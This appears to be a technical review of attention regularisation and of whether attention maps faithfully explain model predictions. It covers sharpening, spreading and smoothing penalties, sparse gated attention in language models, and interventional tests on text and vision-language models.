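Several studies report that matching attention to human highlights also improves accuracy, but the benefit is inconsistent. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026), this matching helped RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, reach a macro F1 of 0.863. Other models gained less or did slightly worse, and attention's agreement with the experts' highlights stayed moderate.

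Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, added a control missing from earlier work. They trained some models to attend to tokens that people had highlighted and others to attend to the same number of random tokens, avoiding the highlights where possible. On ordinary datasets, attending to random tokens often improved accuracy about as much as attending to the highlights. The gains were largest with only 100 or 200 training examples. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that there was nothing to learn, models without an attention penalty began to memorise the training data, while models trained to attend to highlighted or random tokens did not. The accuracy gain therefore seems to come mostly from a general resistance to overfitting, which is unrelated to readability.

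The choice of words did matter when the training data contained a misleading clue. The researchers took 500 film reviews and, in up to three quarters of them, changed the punctuation so that positive reviews ended sentences with exclamation marks and negative ones with question marks. They then tested the models on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the clue reversed. These are the F1 scores when 75% of the training reviews contained the clue:

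| Target for attention | BERT, unmodified reviews | DeBERTa, unmodified reviews | DeBERTa, clue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Random tokens | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Human highlights | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

The penalty is a squared error for BERT and an absolute error for DeBERTa. Human highlights helped most, even though the random targets also excluded the misleading punctuation. Here, a more plausible attention map improved the model because people had marked evidence that stayed reliable when the punctuation did not predict the right answer.

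Herrewijnen and colleagues also tested EAR, which is meant to spread attention, and found that it made little difference. In the experiments with misleading punctuation, DeBERTa's scores with and without EAR are all identical to two decimal places. The formula they print for the penalty is the entropy with a positive sign, which would sharpen attention if added to the loss. If they also kept EAR's second softmax, the penalty would be too weak to sharpen or spread attention much.

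### Smooth maps for diffraction patterns

Words are separate units, but in a spectrum the evidence usually extends over neighbouring positions. Raghavan, Pratiush and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, predicted properties of materials from X-ray diffraction patterns, which show a material's atomic structure as a series of peaks. Ordinary attention pooling gave jagged maps that mostly followed the tallest peaks. SPEAR adds two terms to the loss:

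$$\lambda_\tau(\log\tau - \log\tau_0)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_{\text{smooth}}\sum_j |a_{j+1}-a_j|.$$

The first term penalises the learned softmax temperature τ for departing from a reference value $\tau_0$. Because it uses a logarithm, it penalises half of $\tau_0$ as much as twice $\tau_0$. This term limits concentration only loosely, because the model can also sharpen attention by enlarging the logits.

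The second term penalises differences between neighbouring weights. Neither term is a plain entropy penalty. The table shows how smoothness and entropy differ for attention over 100 positions when no group touches either end of the spectrum.

| Attention map | Entropy in nats | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|
| All on one position | 0 | 2 |
| Equal on 10 separate positions | 2.30 | 2 |
| Equal on two groups of 5 neighbours | 2.30 | 0.4 |
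| Equal on one group of 10 neighbours | 2.30 | 0.2 |
| Equal on all 100 positions | 4.61 | 0 |

Entropy is the same for the three middle maps, but the smoothness term is much lower for the one with a single continuous block. The smoothness term is lowest when attention is uniform, so weighting it heavily spreads attention over all tokens.

To test the method against a known answer, Raghavan and colleagues generated 500 artificial spectra, each with three peaks and some noise. The model had to predict the height of the third peak. Ordinary attention put substantial weight on all three peaks, while SPEAR's attention formed a smooth hump over the third. Both models predicted the height accurately, with nearly identical errors.

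It is unclear which term caused the single peak. The smoothness term alone cannot explain it, since three blocks of ten positions have the same sum of differences (0.2) as one block of ten. The cause may be the temperature, or the interaction of both terms with the prediction loss. The published maps show three combinations of the two strengths, but neither term alone.

When both regularisation strengths were varied, validation error was lowest in a middle range, where the attention map was also smooth and well placed. Error was higher with little or no regularisation, which left the map fragmented, and with too much, which spread attention beyond the relevant peak. The paper shows these results in a shaded chart and doesn't give the strengths in the text, so the size of the range is hard to judge. The near-identical errors in the three-peak test suggest that the gain in accuracy can be very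 small.

The researchers also tested both methods on real measurements from a film of mixed rare-earth zirconates. When the task was to predict the position of the second peak, SPEAR attended to that peak, while ordinary attention again followed peak height. The next task was to predict thermal conductivity, for which nobody knew the right map in advance. SPEAR emphasised a peak that the researchers had overlooked in an earlier analysis. The peak's position had a rank correlation of 0.44 with conductivity, and the researchers suspect that both reflect a distortion in the crystal, though they cannot rule out an effect of crystal orientation. The map was still readable enough to suggest a hypothesis they could test.

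### Making language models attend to less

Work on language models has gone furthest in removing attention on purpose. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave each pair of a query $i$ and a token $j$ a gate $g_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad P(g_{ij}=1) = \sigma(q_i\cdot k_j),$$

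where σ is the sigmoid function. Training minimises the expected number of open gates. Softmax alone would leave small weights that still carry information, but a closed gate removes a connection completely. A query can also close all its gates, so a head has no need for an attention sink. In the gated GPT-2, attention to the first token was close to zero from the sixth layer onwards.

The researchers set the highest prediction loss they will accept, and training adjusts the penalty strength automatically. While the loss is below that limit, training closes more gates, and when the loss is too high, it weakens the penalty.

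| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Open connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. The targets allow perplexity to rise by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo, so the change made both models slightly worse at predicting text. A 64-token text has 2,080 pairs in which the query can attend to the token, and 0.22% of 2,080 is about five connections per head.

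Simpler maps also made the model's behaviour easier to trace. In a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the change and 9 after it. Across all the tasks, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Nine maps are easier to inspect than 61, but nobody tested whether people understood the smaller circuits better.

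Sparse attention might fail on long texts, so the researchers ran a preliminary check. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a context of 8,192 tokens, once with gates and once without. With about 0.4% of connections open, the gated version found a hidden sentence 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the ungated version, and a hidden passkey 92.2% of the time, compared with 92.5%.

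However, the sparse model often uses different heads and connections from the original. Only 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2, and 5% to 10% of individual connections matched, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. A developer who deploys the sparse model can study its maps directly, but those maps reveal much less about the original model.

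Researchers at Anthropic tried to keep the original model and explain it with simpler attention, which proved harder. *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 account by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes training a layer with many heads to imitate one attention layer of an existing model. The team penalised complexity in each head and, in some variants, also made the attention patterns sparse. Some of the new heads were interpretable, including ones that copied earlier text, but the results were always somewhat messy. The team could not resolve the training difficulties, and it had many design choices but no clear metric for comparing them. The researchers still think the approach could probably work, though not easily.

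Jermyn and colleagues then moved on to smaller questions. In one experiment, they trained a model to describe a layer's attention as a collection of features, each of which could use a weighted combination of several heads' attention patterns. Many features had clean patterns. When each feature could use only one head, the model needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and more of them linked seemingly unrelated tokens. Some of what looks like noise in a single head's map may therefore be part of a pattern that makes sense only across heads. Penalties on individual heads don't address this directly. The researchers still lacked a good explanation of why a model attends where it does.

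### When readability costs accuracy

A penalty can raise the training loss only by a limited amount. Let $L$ be the task loss and $R$ the penalty before multiplication by λ. If training finds the best parameters both with and without the penalty, then

$$L_{\text{with}} - L_{\text{without}} \;\le\; \lambda\,\big(R_{\text{without}} - R_{\text{with}}\big).$$

If training finds the model with the lowest total loss, the penalty can raise the training loss by at most λ times the drop in entropy. Otherwise the unpenalised model would have a lower total loss. The normalised entropy in Nguyen and colleagues' penalty runs from 0 to 1, so at λ = 0.06 the training loss can rise by at most 0.06 for one map, or 0.12 if the penalty adds up the two maps for e-SNLI. Real training does not find the exact optimum, but the bound suggests that even the collapsed maps fit the training data nearly as well as the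 original ones.

This happens when many attention distributions lead to the same predictions. Several tokens may carry the same evidence, as in the digit experiment of Sharma and colleagues, where either of two digits was enough to determine the answer. Each vector may already contain information from its neighbours, as in a recurrent network. Or other heads may perform the needed computation, as in BERT. A developer can then choose a readable distribution with little or no loss of accuracy.

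An attention penalty lowers accuracy when it removes evidence that has no other route to the output. Spreading attention does this to heads that copy a single token, and sharpening it can do the same when the answer depends on two tokens. Penalties based on human highlights have a similar problem if the annotators left out words that the model needs.

Accuracy on new data can also improve, as it did in the middle range for SPEAR and with the misleading punctuation. This is consistent with the bound, which applies only to the training data. A penalty that makes the model fit the training data slightly worse may also make it rely less on noise or on a clue that fails elsewhere.

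If we plot accuracy and plausibility against penalty strength, the shape of the curves depends on the penalty:

- With a sharpening penalty, plausibility rises a little, then falls as useful words disappear. Accuracy is level at first and then declines. On e-SNLI, the F-score is 0.815 at λ = 0 and about 0.793 at λ = 0.06, where the example map is already too narrow to make sense.
- With human highlights, plausibility climbs steeply and then flattens, while accuracy can stay level throughout. In English, Eilertsen and colleagues measured an IoU F1 of 0.019 at a strength of 0, 0.537 at 10 and 0.572 at 100. In a Portuguese version of the experiment, it was 0 at a strength of 0, 0.387 at 0.05, 0.716 at 10 and 0.751 at 100. The macro F1 for classification was 0.903 without the penalty, peaked at 0.921 at a strength of 0.5, and was 0.910 at 10.
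- With SPEAR's terms, both accuracy and readability are best in the middle, although the published text gives no values for the strengths.

None of these experiments measured such a curve for a plain spreading penalty. If a map starts out too narrow, plausibility should rise until the map covers roughly what a person would mark, then fall as irrelevant tokens enter. ACMIL's higher score for locating tumours fits the rising part, though ACMIL spread attention by other means. Anyone who measures the full curve should use a score such as IoU as well as AUPRC, because AUPRC can stay high for an almost uniform map as long as the tokens people marked still rank first.

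## Does a readable map show what the model relied on?

Eilertsen and colleagues made one of BERT's attention maps far more plausible, but the rest of the model may still rely on the same words as before. To test whether a map is faithful, researchers have to change the attention weights or the input and see how the output changes.

### Weight without influence

A token's attention weight can differ from its influence because the vector at its position also contains information from other tokens. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* uses gradients to measure how much each input word affects each internal vector in recurrent and transformer classifiers. The normalised entropy of this influence averaged between 0.46 and 0.93, where 0 would mean each vector depended on a single word. It was 0.71 for the recurrent softmax model on IMDB film reviews. In a review of average length, 179 words,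 this is equivalent to about 40 words influencing each vector equally.

Values also differ in size. Suppose a classifier averages three words, and each word's value is a single number that measures its support for the label "negative":

| Word | Weight | Value | Contribution (weight × value) | Output if the word is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.75 |
| slow | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
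| awful | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The output, 0.76, is the sum of the contributions. "Awful" contributes most despite having the smallest weight, and "film", with the largest weight, contributes least.

The last column shows that a word's measured effect depends on the type of intervention. Deleting "film" and rescaling the other weights to sum to one changes the output more than deleting either of the other words, because its weight moves to them. Setting its value to zero would change the output by only 0.06. Attention sinks behave similarly, since their values are small but removing them moves their weight to other tokens.

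A penalty can flatten this map without changing what the classifier uses. If the weights become equal and the values change to 0.18, 0.90 and 1.20, every contribution stays the same. In a transformer, later layers can also compensate for a smaller weight. If a token's contribution lies in its own direction in the output vector, the next layer can cancel a tenfold cut in weight by multiplying that direction by ten.

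*Order in the Court* (2021), a study of disagreement between explanation methods, mentions a partial remedy by Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), who consider the size of the transformed vectors as well as the weights. This would put the three words in the right order, but it does not undo the mixing of tokens in earlier layers.

### Different weights, same prediction

The best-known challenge to treating attention maps as explanations is Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They trained recurrent networks with attention pooling to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence implies another, then ran three tests.

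"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in output when the word is removed. It used Kendall's τ to measure agreement, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between attention and the gradient measure ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 across datasets and classes. For negative IMDB reviews it was 0.36, so attention and the gradient put about 68% of word pairs in the same order.

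Next, they shuffled the trained attention weights among the words 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was often small even when one word had held most of the weight. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste", yet shuffling changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006.

Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 for text classification, or 0.05 for question answering. For the same review, weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" gave the same 0.01 probability of being positive. They often found weights that barely overlapped with the originals.

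This result arises partly because there are far more weights than equations they must satisfy. A review with 179 words has 179 weights, which must sum to one and produce the original output, a single number. Those two equations leave 177 degrees of freedom, though no weight can be negative. In the three-word example, weights of (0.27, 0.73, 0) and (0.83, 0, 0.17) both give the original output of 0.76.

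The test is also lenient because it measures changes in probability. If the predicted probability is 0.01, anything between 0 and 0.02 counts as the same prediction, so the output before the final sigmoid can take any value below about −3.9. New weights could double or triple the evidence for "negative" and still pass.

Attention behaved more intuitively on hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes. Shuffling the attention weights changed those predictions a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words, such as "diabetic", determine the prediction for these records. They also say that other attention designs might give different results.

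### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text instead of having a trained model produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

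They first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. On two news datasets, models trained with uniform weights did almost as well as models with learned attention, with F1 scores of 0.960 against 0.964 and 0.934 against 0.942. Shuffling weights on such tasks is bound to have little effect, so they dropped both datasets.

They also trained eight models with different random seeds to see how much the attention maps vary by chance. The maps were stable on single sentences from film reviews (SST) but varied a good deal on records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative maps that Jain and Wallace found for these records less surprising.

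To test whether the learned weights mark useful words, they gave them to a simpler network that processes each word separately and cannot see its neighbours. They also trained an adversary, a full model that had to reproduce the original model's predictions while attending to different words. The adversary's loss subtracts λ times the KL divergence between its attention and the original's, so it is a penalty on resembling the original map. These are the F1 scores:

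| Dataset | Full model, learned attention | Full model, uniform attention | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, learned weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

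The learned weights helped the simple network on all four datasets, and they worked better than weights it learned for itself. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of them. Ordinary training therefore tends to put weight on informative words. But the simple network is a different model, so these results are evidence about the task, not direct evidence of what the original model relied on.

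The adversary also shows how far a penalty can move attention without ruining a classifier. On IMDB, the adversary whose weights reduced the simple network's F1 score to 0.700 scored 0.905 itself. With a stronger penalty (λ = 0.01), its attention had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.691 from the original's, where 0.693 is the maximum and means no overlap. Its F1 score was still 0.885, against 0.906 with no penalty. The adversary's vectors must have carried the evidence to whichever positions received the weight.

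Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that finding such models should make people cautious about looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention. They disagreed with Jain and Wallace mainly about what this implies. Attention can be useful for finding relevant words even if another map would fit the same prediction. But a developer who adds a penalty is choosing among those possible maps, so a sensible-looking result is weak evidence that the map is faithful.

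### Making the weights matter

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, looked for the cause of these results in the vectors that attention averages. If the classifier after the pooling layer is linear, its output before the sigmoid is

$$\sum_t a_t\,(w^\top h_t + b),$$

where $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, and $w$ and $b$ belong to the classifier. Each bracket is the output the model would give if that position had all the weight. In ordinary recurrent classifiers, they found that most positions would give nearly the same prediction as the whole text, even at neutral words. Averaging nearly equal numbers gives nearly the same result whatever the weights, so shuffling them has little effect.

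Their remedy was to keep each $h_t$ close to the vector $e_t$ of its own input word. One version adds a penalty on $\|h_t - e_t\|^2$, averaged over words, to the loss. This L2 penalty applies to the difference between two vectors and doesn't spread or sharpen attention. Other versions give the pooling layer direct access to the word vectors or train the network to predict masked words as well.

They prefer a model whose positions give a lower average probability to the predicted class, as long as accuracy does not suffer. A probability near 0.5 means a position is neutral, so a low average suggests that only a few positions determine the decision. They also favour a model if shuffling the weights does more damage. The table compares the ordinary model with the L2 version, and its F1 figures are averages over five runs.

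| Dataset | F1 score | Drop in F1 after shuffling | Average probability per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 → 83.5 | 5.0 → 18.0 | 0.712 → 0.586 |
| AG News | 95.9 → 95.0 | 3.9 → 14.6 | 0.887 → 0.615 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 → 91.4 | 14.1 → 43.2 | 0.811 → 0.577 |
| IMDB | 88.3 → 87.1 | 13.4 → 43.3 | 0.625 → 0.533 |
| Anemia | 92.4 → 91.3 | 22.4 → 27.6 | 0.568 → 0.531 |

Predictions came to depend much more on the attention weights, while F1 fell by about one point on most datasets. The effect may be smaller in deeper networks. With three recurrent layers, shuffling the weights lowered the IMDB score by only 1.4 points in the ordinary model and by 21.3 points in the model with the L2 penalty.

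These results are good evidence that the weights matter more, but weaker evidence that they fall on the right words. The average probability would also be low if the few decisive positions held irrelevant words. Tutek and Šnajder define relevance by human judgement, so their test of faithfulness is partly a test of plausibility. Most of the datasets also have no human highlights to check the weights against.

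Regularising the vectors may be more useful than regularising the weights alone for getting a map that is both spread out and faithful. In the ordinary model, spreading the weights can have little effect because the vectors at many positions already contain the answer. If each vector stays close to its own word, moving weight to another word changes the evidence that reaches the classifier.

### When the relevant part is known

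In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) avoided human judgement by building tasks in which the relevant part of the input is known. Each input is a mosaic of nine small photographs from CIFAR-10. Exactly one shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the model has to identify which of the three it is. The other eight photographs come from the remaining classes. One network scores each photograph, softmax turns the scores into weights, and a second network classifies the weighted average. The training data include the correct label but not the position of the relevant photograph.

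They measured how often the relevant photograph got the highest score. Accuracy did not guarantee this. On simpler artificial data, they trained models with 100% accuracy that picked the right part only about 67% to 70% of the time, and explained this in three ways:

- The scoring network ranked one of the three classes below the background. The classifier learned that an average made up mostly of background meant that class.
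- The scoring network was too simple to separate the relevant parts from the background, but the classifier could still learn from its mistakes.
- The classifier was powerful enough to read the answer from a nearly uniform average, so the scoring network had no need to find the relevant part.

They then tested whether encouraging sparse attention helps. One method added an entropy term that penalises high entropy, which sharpens attention. Others replaced softmax with sparsemax or with spherical softmax, which squares the scores and divides by their sum. They also tested hard attention, which passes on a single photograph. They ran each method twice, averaging the photographs themselves in one run and features from the scoring network's sixth layer in the other.

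| Method | Photographs: accuracy | Correct focus | Entropy | Features: accuracy | Correct focus | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 1.03 | 95.1% | 86.2% | 1.13 |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 0.81 | 95.4% | 83.6% | 0.85 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 0.49 | 94.2% | 85.5% | 0.71 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 1.06 | 95.1% | 91.3% | 1.27 |
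| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 0.07 | 74.5% | 86.5% | 0.12 |

The penalty lowered entropy in both settings without improving focus. Spherical softmax improved focus in both, although its attention was slightly more spread out than ordinary softmax's. Pandey and colleagues conclude that methods designed for sparsity can improve interpretability, but that sparsity doesn't explain these gains. On their artificial dataset, neither sparsemax nor spherical softmax beat ordinary softmax when the model averaged the raw inputs.

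A map can be faithful even when its focus is incorrect. When the classifier identifies a class from an average of background photographs, a map that highlights the background accurately shows what the classifier received. The map disagrees with the rule that generated the label because the model has learned a different rule.

### Interventions on vision-language models

Recent work has moved to models that answer questions about images, where researchers can hide part of the image and ask again. *AnswerMap* (2026) compares attention with a new map that needs no access to the model's internals. The method cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether it contains the relevant object or answer. Each cell's score in the 8 × 8 map is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column.

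One test asks the model to point at an object and checks whether the map is high at that point. The other hides the map's eight highest cells, an eighth of the image, and counts how many previously correct answers change. These are results for Qwen3-VL-4B on descriptions of objects (RefCOCOg), questions about text in images (TextVQA), and questions about objects and their relations (GQA):

| Map | AUC at the model's own point | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
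|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Hiding one cell at a time | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention scored below chance at matching where the model itself pointed, even in the best of the model's 36 layers. A proposed explanation is that much of the weight sits on sink tokens, so the map hardly changes with the question. This fits the study by Zhang, Martin and colleagues, in which moving attention off image sinks greatly improved the maps but barely changed the answers.

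The below-chance result concerns where the model points, which may differ from what an answer depends on. The deletion test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, and its results are mixed. Hiding the most attended region changed more than twice as many answers as hiding a random region on TextVQA, but slightly fewer on GQA. The pointing result also varies by model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention at the best layer had an AUC of 0.634, above chance but below AnswerMap's 0.823.

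Attention was a much better guide to what the model relied on in *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026). The model has a visual grounder, a trained component that attends to image regions relevant to the question. Hiding the regions it attended to most cut accuracy on V\* Bench from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. Attention weight also matched influence in the token swaps by Varre and colleagues, probably because their model had only one layer and one head.

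Even an accurate map of the relevant evidence is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models and found a correlation of −0.012 between attention entropy and correctness. Yet hiding the most attended 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Attention therefore affected the answers, but they were no more reliable when it was sharper. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of one model predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.725, compared with 0.956 for a classifier that used a single internal vector.

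A model can also attend to the right evidence and fail to use it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that deep layers often attend to the relevant region even when the answer is wrong, and that highlighting this region for the model improves its answers. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which the model attended to the correct object but stated the wrong attribute for it. A reader who saw only the attention map would probably trust those answers too much.

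Bastings and Filippova (2020), whom *Order in the Court* cites, ask why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when other measures of importance already exist. The AnswerMap results give some support to their doubt. Hiding one cell at a time, an old and simple method, beat attention on both tests in the 4-billion-parameter model, though it needed 65 passes through the model for each map.

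### Before and after a spreading penalty

The results for AEM and EAR cover accuracy, bias and some example maps, so they do not show whether spreading makes attention more faithful. The experiments in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* come closer, although they change the attention function and not the training loss. In place of softmax, they use

$$\arg\min_p\ \|p - z\|^2 - \lambda\|p\|^2,$$

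where $z$ are the logits (in the simplest version) and $p$ must be a valid attention distribution. A negative λ adds an L2 penalty that spreads the weights, while a positive λ sharpens them. Completing the square shows that this is sparsemax applied to $z/(1-\lambda)$, so λ acts as a temperature.

On IMDB, the correlation between attention weights and the importance of input words fell as λ rose, so more spread attention agreed better with the other measures. This evidence is limited because Kendall's τ, like AUPRC, depends only on the order of the weights. Comparisons of softmax with sparsemax were also mixed. In the recurrent model, the correlation with gradients fell from 0.36 to 0.31 on IMDB but rose from 0.25 to 0.45 on SST.

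The paper also reports negative correlations, from −0.41 to −0.94, between λ and the entropy of word importance. These would mean that importance became less spread out as attention got sparser, although the paper suggests that sparser attention spreads importance over more words.

A direct test could use AEM's pooling classifier, which does not mix patches before pooling, on CAMELYON16. Researchers would train it at several penalty strengths, with several random seeds each. In each trained model, they would replace the vectors of random groups of patches with an average patch vector, keep the weights fixed, and record the change in the output before the sigmoid. The map is faithful to the extent that groups with more total weight cause larger changes. Repeating the test with the patches deleted and the weights rescaled would show whether the result depends on the type of intervention.

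Hiding only the top few patches would underrate the penalised model's map. If the penalty makes the model rely on a thousand patches instead of ten, hiding ten will have less effect, even though the broader map is accurate. Comparing the attention weight on a group of patches with the effect of hiding that group, across groups of many sizes, avoids this problem.

The test also needs two controls. One is a model regularised to the same accuracy by subsampling, as in the AEM experiments. The other is the unpenalised model's map, redrawn with a higher softmax temperature so that its entropy matches the penalised map's. If the redrawn map predicts the unpenalised model's responses equally well, the penalty has improved the map no more than a change of colour scale would.

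One could run the same test on mosaics like those of Pandey and colleagues, varying the number of relevant photographs. If only one of the nine photographs is relevant, a strong spreading penalty should move attention weight onto irrelevant ones. If six are relevant, it should move weight onto relevant photographs that the unpenalised model ignored. If replacing the newly highlighted photographs hardly changes the output, the penalty has changed the map without changing what the model relies on.
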